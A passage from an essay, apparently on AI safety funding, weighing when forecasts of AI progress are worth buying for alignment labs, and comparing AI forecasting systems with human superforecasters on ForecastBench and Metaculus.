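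A funder that supports all five labs can pay for the panel and add up the labs' gains, but it should count only the labs whose choice might change. If all five were at 10 or 70 percent, the panel would be worthless to them no matter how many people read it. The Forecasting Research Institute has targets for prominent citations of its work, which is understandable when it can't publish its cases, but a funder can't tell from a citation count whether a forecast could have changed any lab's choice.

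When a lab estimates what a forecast is worth, it also has to subtract what it already knows from public forecasts. A second panel of forecasters adds little to an equally good free one, so a lab should rarely pay for another opinion on when AGI will arrive. It has more reason to pay for answers that nobody else would commission, such as whether its monitoring method will still work on next year's models, whether a particular AI company will adopt the method, or whether an unpublished result favours one agenda over another. The lab may be the only organisation with the data to answer such questions, and the only one whose plans depend on the answers.

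An alignment lab can often start with forecasts from its own staff. In a comment under Abramovitch's post, the economist reported that as few as five forecasts capture much of the benefit of a crowd. In his or her data on social-science questions, averaging cut the mean squared error by about 60 percent, and small statistical adjustments cut the remainder by about 60 percent again, leaving roughly a sixth of the original error. An employee of Founders Pledge, a charity that has funded forecasting, asked people what a forecasting team would do for a security think tank. Almost all saw good forecasts as something like a by-product and valued the process more, because it makes people write useful questions, break their reasoning into parts and find out where they disagree. An alignment lab needs some of this anyway, since it has to estimate the payoffs of its agendas before it can put a value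 on any forecast.

AI companies can also fund forecasts. According to one commenter, some already pay the Forecasting Research Institute for forecasts that help them plan safety work. These companies need to know when their own models will cross a danger threshold, so it seems fair for them to pay. But a company that keeps its forecast private can ignore it without anyone knowing, which is a reason for governments or philanthropists to fund public forecasts on some of the same questions.

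### AI forecasters

The price of an ordinary forecast has collapsed. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. In Alexander (2026), *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he describes asking FutureSearch's system whether Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. It took five minutes, cited 212 sources and charged him $8 for an answer of 7 percent. A competing system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10. (That three forecasters agree doesn't make them right, particularly if they rely on the same evidence.)

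The Forecasting Research Institute compares such systems with people on ForecastBench, which uses Brier scores, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. Earlier in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 points, about a year of AI progress, and projected parity for November. In July, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The best of these systems came from Cassi AI, and others from xAI and Google DeepMind.

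Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that superforecasters had last taken part in 2024, so the institute was comparing new AI systems with an old human result. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute lists the same problem among its caveats. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare forecasters who answered different questions, and it planned a new human round for the autumn.

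Metaculus compared people and AI systems more directly by having them answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the top ten, so a lab can't simply average whatever systems it finds.

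Both tests are a weak guide to the questions an alignment lab would ask. About half of ForecastBench relies on questions from prediction platforms, and forecasters see the current market price for those questions. Dominus (2026) tested whether any of 527 forecasters had improved on that price in *The Copier Line*. After allowing for the number of tests, none had, and 442 had done worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. There is no market on whether a lab's unpublished method will work, so an AI forecaster would have to answer that question without a market price.

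AI forecasting systems are also weak at predicting AI progress. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and in September OpenAI's agents settled one of them, Navier–Stokes. Todd found that superforecasters do worse than experts on this subject, so an AI system that matches superforecasters may do worse than experts too. The researchers Alexander spoke to thought AI was also still worse than the best people at conditional questions, though they were preparing a better test.

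### What a lower price changes

AI forecasters reduce both the price and the delay in the purchase rule to almost nothing, but a forecast's value still depends on its accuracy and on the lab's beliefs and options. The table applies the rule to a panel that is right 70 percent of the time, first with the original price and delay, then with neither.

| The lab's situation | Value of the panel, in units | Worth commissioning from people? | Worth using if free and immediate? |
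|---|---|---|---|
| Agendas S and L, 40% chance of early arrival | 1.02 | Yes | Yes |
| The same, with a robust agenda that yields 7 | 0.42 | No | Yes |
| The same, with a robust agenda that yields 7.7 | 0 | No | No |
| Agendas S and L, 60% chance of early arrival | 0 | No | No |

Making the forecast free changes only the second lab's decision, because its panel was useful but not worth the price. The last two labs would make the same choice whatever the panel said, so even a free forecast has no value to them.

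A lower price also makes less accurate forecasts worth having. In the first row, a panel had to be right about 65 percent of the time to cover the original costs, but a free panel has to be right only 54.5 percent of the time. If a lab believes a panel is right 70 percent of the time when it is no better than chance, and switches to L whenever the panel forecasts "late", the lab loses 0.30 units on average, or one and a half researcher-years, even if the advice is free.

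Cheap forecasts can at least be tested for little money. At $8 each, the roughly 35 independent questions needed to tell a 70 percent panel from one at the threshold would cost $280. The lab would have to choose questions like the ones it cares about and wait for the outcomes, because a system may already have the answers to questions about past events. The lab could also ask the main question again on the morning it signs a compute contract, so that the forecast is current.

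If every lab can buy its own forecast for $8, free-riding is much less of a problem. The expensive part is the evidence forecasters depend on, such as METR's tests of new models and surveys of people who know things that aren't online. That evidence is still a public good, and a funder that wants better forecasts of AI capabilities probably has more reason to pay for it than for another forecasting platform.
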